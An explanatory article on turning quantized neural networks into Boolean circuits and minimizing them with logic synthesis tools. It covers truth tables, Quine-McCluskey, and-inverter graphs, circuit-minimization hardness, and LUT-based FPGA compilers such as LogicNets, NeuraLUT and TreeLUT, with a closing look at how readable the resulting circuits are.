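# Logic synthesis and circuit minimization applied to trained neural networks

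## How a neural network becomes a Boolean circuit, and how synthesis tools shrink it

Logic synthesis automatically translates a Boolean function into a circuit and searches for a smaller or faster circuit that computes the same function. A Boolean function takes a fixed number of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one or more bits. The circuit is made of gates, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Chip designers have used synthesis programs since the 1980s. The designer specifies what the hardware should compute, and the program produces a netlist, which is a list of gates and the wires between them.

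Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers learned in training (its weights), adds up the products and turns the sum into an output, its activation. The weights and activations are fractional numbers, often with 16 or 32 bits of precision. Quantization restricts the weights or activations to a few discrete values. Once every input and activation is a short string of bits, each neuron maps bits to bits, so it is a Boolean function, and so is the whole network. A synthesis tool can then work on the network as it would on any other design.

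One reason to convert a trained network into a Boolean circuit is that circuits of gates are fast and use little power, which matters for a network that has to run inside a sensor or a particle detector. A more speculative reason is that a circuit is finite and exact, so a person might be able to analyze a small enough one and see what the network had learned. Engineers built synthesis tools to produce efficient hardware, and it is far from obvious that the tools also help people understand what a network has learned.

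### A neuron as a table

A simple example is a neuron with three binary inputs, a, b and c, each with weight 1. The neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum reaches a threshold of 2, so it computes the majority function, which returns the value that at least two of the inputs share. Three bits have only eight combinations, so an eight-row truth table describes the neuron's entire behaviour.

| a | b | c | sum | output |
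|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Such a list is a truth table (the sum column only shows the working). Once the table exists, the weights no longer matter. A neuron with weights 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 and a threshold of 1.7 has the same table, so it computes the same Boolean function.

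A neuron with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs, so a table of 2^n rows describes it fully, whatever its weights and whatever function it applies to the weighted sum. If the output has several bits, the table has one output column for each. Here n counts input bits rather than incoming connections, so a neuron that receives four activations of three bits each has a fan-in of 12 bits and a table of 4,096 rows.

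Hardware can store such a table directly. A lookup table, or LUT, is a small memory that uses the input bits as an address and outputs the bit stored there. LUTs are the basic elements of an FPGA, a chip whose lookup tables and wiring can be reprogrammed to form any digital circuit that fits. A typical LUT has six inputs and so holds 64 bits. The majority neuron needs eight of those bits.

A neuron with n input bits has a truth table of 2^n rows, which quickly becomes too large to write out. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (Brudermueller, Shung et al., 2020) turned small medical classifiers into logic. One of them took 27 features of a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding and had hidden layers of five, four and three neurons. At seven bits per number, a neuron in the first layer has 189 input bits, so its table would have about 8 × 10^56 rows. Even a neuron in the second layer,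 with only five incoming activations, would need 34 billion rows.

So nobody writes out the full table of an ordinary neuron. The FPGA compiler LogicNets limits the fan-in before training so that every table stays small. Another approach is to fill in only some of the rows. A third is to skip the table and build the neuron's arithmetic out of gates, with multipliers for the weights and adders for the sum. Brudermueller and colleagues did this as a baseline for their own method, using a network with twelve hidden neurons. With seven bits per number, the network became a circuit of 14,314 two-input AND gates, and its accuracy fell from 83.28% to 70.36%. With 18 bits, it recovered its full accuracy, but the circuit had 123,389 gates. Rounding the numbers caused the loss of accuracy, and a synthesis tool that preserves the circuit's function will also preserve the resulting errors.

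### From eleven gates to five

The most direct route from a truth table to a circuit uses only the rows whose output is 1. Write AND as multiplication, OR as addition, and a′ for the inverse of a. The majority neuron has four true rows, and they give

a′bc + ab′c + abc′ + abc.

This form is a sum of products. Each of the four products has three terms and needs two two-input AND gates, and joining the products takes three OR gates. The total is 11 gates if inverters are free, as they are in most ways of counting. Brudermueller and colleagues describe the form as plain memorization because it has one product for every input that should produce a 1.

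Minimization, the part of synthesis that reduces the number of gates, terms or lookup tables, starts from a simple observation. The products abc′ and abc differ only in c, so between them they cover the case "a and b are both 1, whatever c is", and ab can replace the pair. The product abc can also pair up with ab′c to give ac, and with a′bc to give bc. Using it three times is fine, because repeating a term in an OR changes nothing. The result is

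ab + ac + bc,

with three AND gates and two OR gates, five in all.

In the 1950s Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey made this into a systematic procedure. It starts with all the true rows, merges every pair that differs in a single bit, and repeats this on the results until no merger is possible. The products left over are the prime implicants, terms that can't lose another variable without also covering a row whose output should be 0. The procedure then picks the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every true row. For the majority neuron, all three prime implicants have to stay, because only bc covers row 011, only ac covers row 101 and only ab covers row 110.

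Larger functions are much harder to minimize exactly, because the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and picking the smallest covering set is itself a hard problem. Espresso, a program that Robert Brayton and others developed at IBM in the early 1980s, is faster than exact methods and usually finds a good set, but it can't guarantee that the set is the smallest. It starts with a set of products that covers the function. It then expands each product by dropping variables where it can, deletes products that the others already cover, and shrinks some of the remaining ones so that they can expand in a different direction. It repeats these steps until the set stops improving.

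Even the smallest sum of products for a neuron is often much larger than necessary, because it is limited to two levels, a layer of ANDs and then an OR. A majority neuron with 15 inputs, for example, has one prime implicant for each way of choosing eight inputs. All of them are indispensable, so the smallest two-level form has 6,435 products. A circuit with more levels can add up the inputs instead. Eleven full adders (small standard circuits that add three bits) turn the 15 bits into a four-digit binary number, whose leading digit is 1 exactly when the sum is eight or more. At five two-input gates per adder, if exclusive-or counts as one gate, the circuit needs 55 gates.

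### From five gates to four

Circuits with more than two levels can reuse intermediate results. In the small example, c appears in two of the three products, and factoring it out gives

ab + c(a + b).

This takes two AND gates and two OR gates, one gate fewer than before. Multi-level optimization consists mostly of repeating this operation over thousands of neurons.

The usual data structure is the and-inverter graph, or AIG. *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026) defines an AIG as containing only two-input AND gates, with inversions marked on the wires. An OR gate becomes an AND gate with inverted inputs and output, because a + b equals the inverse of a′b′, so the four-gate majority circuit becomes an AIG with four nodes. The number of nodes is a standard measure of size, and the gate counts for the bleeding classifier above are AIG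 nodes. One function can have many different AIGs, so there is room to improve a circuit but no canonical form to aim for.

ABC, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley, is the standard academic tool for AIGs. The names of its methods recur throughout work on neural circuits.

Structural hashing is the simplest way to shrink the circuit. Before adding a node to the graph, the program checks whether a node with the same two inputs already exists, and reuses it if so.

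Rewriting takes a small region of the graph, works out which function it computes, and replaces it with a smaller circuit for the same function if the program has one. There are only 65,536 possible functions of four inputs, so a library can store good circuits for them. For example, a region of the form ab + ac + bc would match the entry for majority and be replaced with ab + c(a + b). According to *OpenABC-D* (2021), which introduced a large dataset of synthesis runs, ABC also has a variant that accepts replacements that don't immediately shrink the circuit. These rearrange the graph, which sometimes allows a later pass to find a new reduction. A related operation, resubstitution, tries to express a node using other nodes already in the circuit.

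Hashing and rewriting are local, so they can miss that two distant parts of a circuit compute the same function. Suppose one part of a network's circuit computes ab + ac + bc and another computes ab + c(a + b). Hashing will merge the two copies of ab but not the final nodes, which have different inputs even though their outputs always match. SAT sweeping can find and merge such nodes. As *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes the method, the program first feeds random inputs through the circuit and groups nodes whose outputs have matched so far. For each candidate pair, it then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying a logical formula, to look for an input on which the two nodes differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program removes one node and connects its outgoing wires to the other.

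The last stage, mapping, translates the optimized graph into the parts available on the chip. For an FPGA, this means covering the graph with pieces that have at most six inputs each, because any such piece fits in one LUT regardless of how many gates it contains. The majority neuron fits in one LUT in both its four-gate and eleven-gate versions, so the algebra above saves nothing on this hardware if the neuron is mapped alone. Simplification helps only when it lets several neurons share a LUT or brings a larger piece of logic within the six-input limit.

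### Which steps change the function

Writing out a complete truth table, merging products, factoring, hashing, rewriting, SAT sweeping and mapping all preserve the function exactly, so the final circuit gives the same output as the quantized neuron on every possible input. For SAT sweeping, *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* gives a proof that the program is correct. Bugs aside, only quantization and the use of don't-cares can change the network's behaviour.

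A don't-care is an input combination for which the minimizer can set the output to either 0 or 1. Suppose inputs a and b of the majority neuron are always equal. Only the rows 000, 001, 110 and 111 occur, so the other four are don't-cares. In the rows that do occur, the output equals a, so the minimizer can replace all the gates with a single wire from a.

The wire is an exact replacement for the neuron if earlier parts of the circuit force a and b to be equal, because the other rows can then never arise. If a and b were merely equal in all the training data, the wire computes a different function. On input 011 the neuron outputs 1 and the wire outputs 0, and on 100 the neuron outputs 0 and the wire outputs 1. NullaNet and the medical classifiers of Brudermueller and colleagues rely on this second, riskier kind of simplification, in the hope that the simpler function will also do well on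 new cases. There is some reason to expect this, since each variable dropped from a product doubles the number of inputs the product covers, and the added inputs are close to the old ones, so the circuit extends what it does on known cases to similar ones. But whether this works depends on the data, and no theorem of Boolean algebra guarantees it.

### Why nobody finds the smallest circuit

All of these tools use heuristics on large circuits, so they may not find the smallest one. *OpenABC-D* treats synthesis as a sequence of decisions in which an engineer or a program chooses a "recipe" of transformations, and different recipes produce different circuits.

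Theorists study this as the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines the input as a truth table T and a number s, and the answer as yes if some circuit of size at most s computes T. For the majority neuron, T is 00010111. The four-gate circuit shows that the answer is yes for s = 4. The answer for s = 3 is no, but proving this requires ruling out every three-gate circuit.

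If inverters are free, the smallest circuit of AND and OR gates that computes the majority of a, b and c has four gates. Three gates have six inputs between them, and at least two of those carry the output of another gate. That leaves at most four for a, b and c, so at least two of the variables enter the circuit only once. The first gate has two variables as its inputs, and at least one of them enters only once; call that one a and the other b. Fixing b at the value that forces this gate's output (0 for an AND, 1 for an OR, the reverse if b passes through an inverter) makes the circuit independent of a. The majority function still depends on a for either value of b, so a three-gate circuit can't compute it.

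Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, as Carmosino, Dang and Jackman note in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*. This is because there are 2^(2^n) such functions and too few small circuits to compute them all. Yet it is very hard to prove that a particular function needs a large circuit. Trained neurons, however, are far from typical functions. A neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold has a circuit of modest size, because adders need few gates, so a minimizer can produce a much smaller circuit than one built directly from the truth table.

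How hard is MCSP itself? The natural guess is that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No efficient algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, and that question was still open in December 2026, as *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, notes. For several versions of circuit minimization, theorists have a proof:

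- William Masek proved in the late 1970s that finding the smallest two-level form is NP-hard. Ilango, in *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard*, extended this to formulas of any constant depth, with a weaker kind of reduction.
- Minimizing a circuit with several outputs is NP-hard, as Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, list among the known results. A layer of neurons is a function of this kind.
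- They list the partial version as NP-hard too. Here the input is a set of labelled examples, and the task is to find the smallest circuit that agrees with them. This is what a minimizer faces when everything outside the training data is a don't-care.

It is unknown whether the original problem, with a single output and a complete table, is NP-hard. Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, point out that an efficient algorithm for this minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is still very unlikely, because it would rule out pseudorandom functions, on which much of cryptography depends. Such functions look random but have small circuits, whereas a truly random table almost always needs a huge one, so the algorithm could tell them apart. Ilango, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proved a version of NP-hardness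 for circuits with access to a shared random function, and regards this as the strongest evidence so far that MCSP is NP-complete. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai showed in 2000 that a proof by the standard route would also establish circuit lower bounds that no one has managed to prove, which is part of the reason the question is hard to settle.

In 2026, some of the stronger results lost the support of an assumption they relied on, the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH). It holds that 3SAT, a standard satisfiability problem, takes time 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. In July, Cavalar and colleagues used a randomised form of ETH to show that even rough approximation is hard for monotone circuits, which have no inverters. No polynomial-time method can distinguish examples that fit a tiny monotone formula from examples that no monotone circuit of a polynomially larger size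 fits. Monotone functions are not exotic, since any neuron with only positive weights computes one, including the majority neuron.

In October OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm for 3SAT whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, cautions that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that many of the old bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The result on monotone circuits should hold in the same way under a randomised form of that assumption, because its reduction has plenty of slack. The NP-hardness results in the list don't depend on ETH.

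Minimizing a neural network's circuit is harder in practice than these results suggest, because theorists measure the running time of MCSP against the length of the truth table. An algorithm that is "efficient" by that measure could still take time exponential in the number of input bits. The bleeding classifier has 189 input bits, so its truth table is too long to write down. A minimizer has to start from a circuit instead, and finding the smallest equivalent circuit is at least as hard as satisfiability. A perfect minimizer would reduce any circuit that never outputs 1 to the constant 0, so it could be used to determine whether any input makes a circuit output 1. A report that a network compiles to 14,314 gates gives only an upper bound on the minimum, and in nearly every case nobody knows how far above the minimum that bound is.

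### What counts as an improvement

The majority neuron is enough to show that four properties of a circuit are distinct, and that making the circuit smaller does not necessarily improve all of them.

Size is the number of parts in a circuit, counted in gates, products, AIG nodes or lookup tables (LUTs). The measured reduction depends on the unit. The neuron shrank from 11 gates to 4, but it needed one LUT both before and after.

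A circuit with fewer gates often uses less time, energy and chip area on hardware, but not always. A circuit's delay depends on its longest path from input to output, and designers of fast adders use extra gates to shorten that path.

A circuit is modular if it divides into parts with many connections inside each part and few between parts. Minimization can make a circuit less modular. For example, two majority neurons, one with inputs a, b and c and the other with a, b and d, need four gates each when built separately. Both compute ab and a + b, so a tool that shares those two gates reduces the total from eight to six. The shared gates then belong to both neurons, so there is no longer a clean boundary between the neurons for someone who wants to study them one at a time.

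A circuit is readable if a person can state what it or its parts compute and predict its outputs from that statement. For the majority neuron, ab + ac + bc is arguably the most readable of the three circuits, since it shows that any two inputs suffice. The four-gate version is smaller but hides the symmetry, because c seems to play a special role when it doesn't. With 15 inputs, nobody would recognize the function in 6,435 products. The 55-gate version makes sense to someone who can spot the adders, though a tool that optimizes across their boundaries may well erase them. The clearest description is "at least eight of the fifteen inputs are 1", which is roughly what the neuron's weights and threshold expressed before it was converted to gates.

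Synthesis tools optimize circuits for area, delay or power, but not for readability. Brudermueller and colleagues explain that in an AIG, the number of nodes stands for area and the longest path for delay. Newer methods refine these measures. *E-Syn* (2024) searches a wider range of equivalent forms than local rewriting does and scores them with estimates specific to the chip technology, so it can optimize for either area or delay. When two circuits are equal in area, delay and power, nothing in these objectives favors the one a person could follow.

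## LogicNets: replacing each neuron by a lookup table

LogicNets is a method for designing neural networks in which every neuron is small enough to be replaced by a lookup table. Researchers at the chip maker Xilinx developed it for tasks that leave almost no time for computation. In *LogicNets*, Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues (2020) tested it on two such tasks, classifying the debris of particle collisions and detecting malicious network traffic. The method has since led to a family of FPGA compilers.

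LogicNets can't convert most trained networks, because their neurons have far too many input bits for a full truth table. An engineer has to choose a sparse design first and train it from scratch.

### From random wiring to Verilog

The designer chooses the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and two small numbers: how many neurons in the previous layer feed into each neuron, and how many bits each activation has. The product of these two numbers is each neuron's fan-in in bits. A program then picks each neuron's inputs at random, and these connections stay fixed throughout training. Information can still spread through the network because sparse random graphs tend to be expanders, in which even a small group of nodes has many different neighbours.

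Training uses ordinary backpropagation. The weights stay 32-bit fractional numbers, and the network rounds only its activations, usually to four bits or fewer. A small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded output the same, so the gradient is zero and the weight never changes. The standard fix, the straight-through estimator, computes gradients as if the rounding step weren't there.

After training, the program runs each neuron on every combination of input bits and records the outputs in a truth table. These outputs already include the effects of rounding and batch normalization (a rescaling step that stabilizes training). A neuron with six one-bit inputs has ten 32-bit parameters, which take up 320 bits, while its table takes up 64.

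The program then writes each table in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, with one line per row. Akhauri (2019), in *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, the thesis behind LogicNets, prints the code for a toy layer of three neurons with three one-bit inputs each. The first table is the majority function with its output inverted. The other two also have eight rows, but each one's output is just the inverse of a single input, so one inverter can replace the table. The files grow quickly with the number of input bits. A neuron with 15 input bits took 56 seconds to write out, and one with 20 took 34 minutes.

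Finally, Xilinx's synthesis tool Vivado minimizes the tables and maps them onto the FPGA's six-input LUTs. LogicNets places registers between the layers to hold bits from one clock cycle to the next, so the circuit can take in a new input on every cycle. The registers also stop Vivado from merging logic across layers, and Akhauri suggests that a circuit without them might therefore shrink further. In simulation, the synthesized circuits gave the same results as the trained networks.

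### What a table costs

A table with six input bits and one output bit fits in one LUT. With seven input bits it has 128 rows, so two LUTs hold half of it each and a third uses the seventh bit to select between them. A table with eight input bits takes five LUTs. Four of them hold a quarter each, and one LUT is enough to select among the four, because four data bits and two address bits make exactly six inputs. Continuing in this way, a table with X input bits and Y output bits costs

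LUTCost(X, Y) = (Y/3) · (2^(X−4) − (−1)^X).

The term (−1)^X only makes the result a whole number. For a neuron with six two-bit inputs and a two-bit output, X is 12 and Y is 2, so the formula gives 170 LUTs. Umuroglu and colleagues give the example of a network with 128 such neurons, which comes to 21,760 LUTs.

Under this formula, the number of LUTs is proportional to the number of output bits, Y, but roughly doubles with each bit added to the input, X. A neuron with 32 input bits would need about 89 million LUTs, while the largest FPGA on Akhauri's list has 2.5 million. The fan-in therefore has to stay small, and the LogicNets experiments never went above 15 input bits.

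Within that limit, a designer can give a neuron many coarse inputs or a few finer ones. The finer ones often did better. On the particle task, a network with two-bit activations and a predicted cost of 2,120 LUTs scored 88.7%, while the best one-bit network scored 85.3% at a predicted 7,392. (Akhauri's thesis lists the 88.7 as an average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks examples, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies below.)

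### Jets and network packets

The first task comes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where bunches of protons collide 40 million times a second. A collision can produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and a filter has less than a microsecond to select which data to keep. Given 16 measured properties of a jet, the network predicts which of five kinds of particle started it. In the second task, the network uses features of a data packet to classify it as normal or malicious.

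Six networks illustrate the range of results. Their names indicate the task (JSC for jets, NID for intrusion detection) and the size. The fan-in shown applies to most layers, and the last column is the ratio of predicted to synthesized LUTs.

| Network | Fan-in (bits) | Accuracy | Predicted LUTs | Synthesized LUTs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSC-S | 6 | 67.8% | 330 | 214 | 1.5 |
| JSC-M | 12 | 70.6% | 42,075 | 14,428 | 2.9 |
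| JSC-L | 12 | 71.8% | 303,285 | 37,931 | 8.0 |
| NID-S | 14 | 83.88% | 473,308 | 3,586 | 132 |
| NID-M | 14 | 91.30% | 754,292 | 15,949 | 47 |
| NID-L | 15 | 88.68% | 1,021,175 | 25,050 | 41 |

JSC-L classifies a jet in 13 nanoseconds. An earlier FPGA network by Duarte and colleagues took 50 nanoseconds and used more than twice as many LUTs, plus about a thousand of the chip's multiplier blocks, though it was more accurate, at 75%. NID-M beat an earlier binarized network on every measure, with 91.3% accuracy against 90.1% and less than a third of the LUTs. NID-L, however, is larger than NID-M but less accurate.

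### Where the 39-fold reduction comes from

On average, the synthesized circuits were 39 times smaller than the formula predicted. This is the mean of six very different ratios, and the three intrusion networks account for almost all of it, so it is weak evidence that trained networks in general are full of redundant logic that a synthesis tool can remove.

Umuroglu and colleagues examined the most extreme case, NID-S, and found two causes. Vivado deleted many neurons because they had no path to the output, and the remaining tables needed much less hardware than predicted.

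NID-S has 593 neurons in its first layer, 100 in its second and one at the output. The formula assigns 682 LUTs to each of these 694 neurons, which gives the predicted 473,308. But the output neuron reads only seven neurons, and each of those reads seven more, so at most 57 neurons can affect the answer. The other 637 had no path to the output even before training began. Leaving them out cuts the prediction by a factor of 12, to 38,874 LUTs, without any logic minimization in the usual sense.

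The remaining factor of about 11 comes from the tables themselves. Individual neurons took between 10 and 262 LUTs instead of 682, a reduction by a factor of 2.6 to 68. Some of this is a difference in counting, because the formula counts LUTs for work that the FPGA partly does in dedicated selector circuits. Most of the rest is to be expected, because the formula assigns the same number of LUTs to every table with 14 input bits and two output bits, even one filled in at random, and a rounded weighted sum is much more regular than that. For example, if some of the weights are close to zero, the output may not depend on those inputs at all. The smallest neuron's 10 LUTs are what the formula would assign to a table with eight input bits.

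NID-M is a useful check because missing paths matter much less there. At least 200 of its 1,106 neurons have no path to the output, and random wiring would typically leave about 360 without one, which accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Most of its 47-fold reduction must therefore come from tables that need less logic. But this reflects the difference between a weighted sum and an arbitrary table, and much of that difference would presumably exist in a network with random weights. Synthesizing the same networks before training would show how much of the reduction is due to training. Umuroglu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they leave a closer study of minimization to future work.

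So the starting figure is a formula's estimate for an over-provisioned network, and the ratio doesn't measure redundancy in a trained one. Where the formula is close to exact, the savings are modest. In JSC-S, for example, each output bit of a neuron fits in a single LUT, and synthesis reduced the network only from 330 LUTs to 214. *PixLUT* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) reports similar savings for an image classifier built from six-input tables, where synthesis removed 20% of the LUTs in one of the two main layers and 24% in the other.

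### More complicated functions in the same tables

An earlier method, LUTNet, puts only part of each neuron into tables. It starts from a binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values. Multiplying two such values takes one XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs match. The neuron then counts the ones. An XNOR gate wastes most of a LUT's capacity, so LUTNet replaces these gates with trained functions of several inputs and prunes many connections.

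*LUTNet* (2019) reports that four-input functions made the circuits for two image classifiers 2.08 and 1.90 times smaller, with accuracy within 0.3 percentage points. These ratios are much lower than 39 but more informative, because the baseline was a working circuit that had already been losslessly pruned. LUTNet's weakness is that the counting step stays outside the tables and takes up a good deal of the chip.

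LogicNets stores each whole neuron as a lookup table, so a complicated neuron needs no more rows than a simple one with the same number of input bits. LogicNets uses few of the functions that such a table can hold. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 functions from six bits to one bit, and a weighted sum with a threshold can produce only about 15 million of them.

PolyLUT, which Marta Andronic and George Constantinides of Imperial College London introduced in 2023, replaces each neuron's weighted sum of inputs with a polynomial. With three inputs and degree two, the polynomial has ten terms: a constant, the three inputs, their squares and their pairwise products. The hardware needs no extra multipliers because the lookup table contains the results. Guo (2025), in *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs*, lists a PolyLUT network that matches JSC-L's 72% accuracy on jet classification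 with 12,436 LUTs, a third as many as JSC-L uses. But higher-degree polynomials are hard to train, and the benefits of raising the degree diminish quickly above two.

*NeuraLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2024) extends LogicNets by putting a small neural network inside each table. Within this network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and all numbers have full precision. Only the connections between tables are sparse, and only the values they carry are rounded. The small networks are typically four layers deep, so NeuraLUT adds skip connections, which carry a value past some of the layers and make deep networks easier to train. After training, the program tries every input to each small network and records the outputs in a table that replaces it, as LogicNets does for each neuron.

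This improves accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Andronic and Constantinides kept the number and size of the tables fixed and changed only their contents. All the NeuraLUT versions were more accurate than the version with one ordinary neuron per table. Accuracy rose as the hidden networks got deeper, provided they had skip connections. When they cut the circuit from five hidden layers of tables to three smaller ones, NeuraLUT's error rose by 2.18 percentage points, compared with 4.81 for ordinary neurons. On jet classification, a NeuraLUT circuit with 37 tables in two layers reached 72% accuracy with 4,684 LUTs and a delay of 3 nanoseconds.

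Tables built from hidden networks are harder to describe than ordinary LogicNets neurons. An ordinary neuron with three inputs has three weights and a bias, and raising one input always pushes the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. A roughly correct description can therefore say which inputs raise the output, which lower it, and which matters most. In the 37-table jet network, each table comes from a hidden network with 226 parameters, and the same input may raise or lower the output depending on the other inputs. This network has far fewer nodes than JSC-L, which has about 500, but each node is a table of 4,096 rows with no guaranteed pattern.

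Andronic and Constantinides note that, for the same arrangement of tables, NeuraLUT may need more physical LUTs than LogicNets, because synthesis tools have less room to simplify a more complex function. NeuraLUT is smaller overall only because it needs fewer tables.

The extra complexity may not always be worthwhile. When Soegeng and colleagues replaced the small networks inside PixLUT's tables with plain weighted sums, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, fell only from 73.46% to 73.04%. Choosing each table's inputs at random instead of learning them lowered accuracy more, by about two points. This suggests that a designer who wants simple nodes could keep the weighted sums and concentrate on choosing each table's inputs well.

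### Working around the fan-in limit

All of these tables still double in size with every added input bit. Several later methods combine small tables instead of enlarging one.

PolyLUT-Add splits a neuron into sub-neurons and adds their outputs. Guo gives the example of a neuron with six two-bit inputs, which would need a table of 4,096 rows. Two three-input tables and a third table that adds their outputs need only 64 rows each, or 192 in total. Lou, Rademacher and colleagues (2024) found in *PolyLUT-Add* that this reduced LUT use by a factor of 2.0 to 13.9 at similar accuracy. The split neuron can't represent every function the full table could, but it can read more inputs with the same number of LUTs.

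AmigoLUT (2025) trains many small LogicNets, PolyLUT or NeuraLUT networks and averages their outputs, so the hardware needed grows in proportion to the number of networks. According to *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026), plain averaging worked better than two more elaborate ways of combining them. The gains shrink as more networks are added. NeuraLUT-Assemble (2025) arranges small tables in trees, so that the table at the root depends indirectly on many inputs.

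Some competing methods don't use conventional neurons. DWN (differentiable weightless neural network) learns the table entries and the wiring between tables directly, so it is related to the learned logic gate networks. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) similarly trains six-input tables and exports them to Verilog with no conversion step. TreeLUT builds circuits from boosted decision trees instead of a neural network. A boosted classifier adds up the outputs of small trees of yes-or-no tests.

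Guo collected published results for most of these methods. The table gives the number of LUTs at roughly equal accuracy, with the accuracy in brackets where it differs noticeably from the heading.

| Method | Jets, about 72% | Jets, about 75% | Intrusion, 91–92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNets | 37,931 | – | 15,949 |
| PolyLUT | 12,436 | 236,541 | 3,336 |
| NeuraLUT | 4,684 | 92,357 | – |
| PolyLUT-Add | 895 | 36,484 | 1,649 |
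| AmigoLUT | 1,243 (72.9%) | 42,742 (74.4%) | – |
| DWN | 110 (74%) | 720 (75.6%) | – |
| TreeLUT | – | 796 | 89 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the figures come from the original papers, which used different conditions. When Guo rebuilt the larger PolyLUT network on another FPGA, for example, it took 168,746 LUTs instead of 236,541. Different conditions can't explain the large differences, such as DWN needing less than 1% of the LUTs that LogicNets needs on the jet task while being more accurate.

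Training a different network saved far more than minimizing the old one. The two circuits compute different functions, so no function-preserving minimizer could have turned one into the other. The most important redundancy here seems to lie in the choice of function, which synthesis does not change.

In the newest comparison, which uses harder tasks, Soegeng and colleagues ran seven of these table and gate networks on the same FPGA as PixLUT. On CIFAR-10, PixLUT reached 74.9% accuracy with 264,000 LUTs, and the best competitor that fitted on the chip, DWN, reached 61.9% with 38,100. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, PixLUT reached 11.1% on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the competitors that fitted stayed below 3%.

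### Compressing the finished tables

The circuit Vivado produces for a given set of tables can be made smaller. In *ReducedLUT*, Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024) started from the 37-table NeuraLUT network for jets, which took 4,387 LUTs in their own synthesis run. They first applied CompressedLUT, a tool that cuts each table into short pieces, subtracts the smallest value from each piece, and stores one copy of pieces that match after a bit shift. This preserves the function exactly and reduced the circuit to 3,299 LUTs.

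The tool relies on patterns, though, and Cassidy and colleagues observe that the tables of neural networks look close to random. ReducedLUT creates patterns by treating every table row that never comes up in the training data as a don't-care, which is the same risk NullaNet takes. This shrank the circuit to 2,786 LUTs, 36% below the starting point, and kept its accuracy of 72.5%. The saving is measured against a circuit that had been synthesized, unlike the 39-fold figure.

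As a control, they filled the unseen rows with random values. Accuracy on the test data fell only from 72.525% to 72.494%. Much of the content of these tables therefore has almost no effect on the network's performance, and someone studying all 4,096 rows of a table would spend much of their time on entries that real jets hardly ever reach.

The smaller circuits are also slower, running at about 330 to 410 MHz compared with 755 MHz for the original, because each lookup now takes several steps. *ExitLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and Constantinides, 2026) instead accepts a slightly larger circuit to reduce delay. Its circuits can return an answer after an intermediate layer when the input is easy, which cuts the average delay by a factor of 1.41 to 1.89 compared with NeuraLUT-Assemble and adds less than 1% to the number of LUTs.

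### What a person can read in the tables

These papers measure accuracy, LUT count, clock speed and delay. They don't test readability, and none includes an attempt to predict a circuit's outputs from a description of its parts.

PixLUT comes closest. Each node in its first layer reads two colour values, each with eight brightness levels, from neighbouring pixels or the same pixel, so its whole table fits in an eight-by-eight grid. Soegeng and colleagues found from these grids that about two thirds of the 64 nodes only check which of the two values is brighter. Such a node detects edges if the values are the same colour at different positions. If they are different colours, it detects colour contrast, which helps to separate an object from its background. A few nodes only follow the brightness of a single value.

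These descriptions accurately state what the parts compute, and anyone can check them against the grid. But the first layer is the easiest to interpret because its inputs are pixels. The second layer has 768 tables, each of which reads three outputs of the first, and the final stage has 48,000 more. Knowing that a node detects edges doesn't explain why the circuit labels a picture as a truck.

The tables in KANELÉ, a 2026 compiler, should be even easier to inspect. KANELÉ implements Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate function of one variable for each connection and add up the results. A person can plot each function as a curve. Work on KANELÉ has focused on reducing the hardware it needs, however. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (2026) compresses KANELÉ's tables with CompressedLUT, which leaves each curve the same but splits it across several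 smaller tables.

The most promising circuit for a human reader may be TreeLUT's smallest intrusion detector. It has ten decision trees, each at most three tests deep, for a total of at most 70 yes-or-no tests on single bits, and it reaches 92% accuracy with 89 LUTs. Guo calls decision trees "natively interpretable", but the survey's evidence for TreeLUT covers only accuracy and hardware. If a person can follow this circuit, it is because the model was built from ten shallow trees, which were already simple before synthesis.

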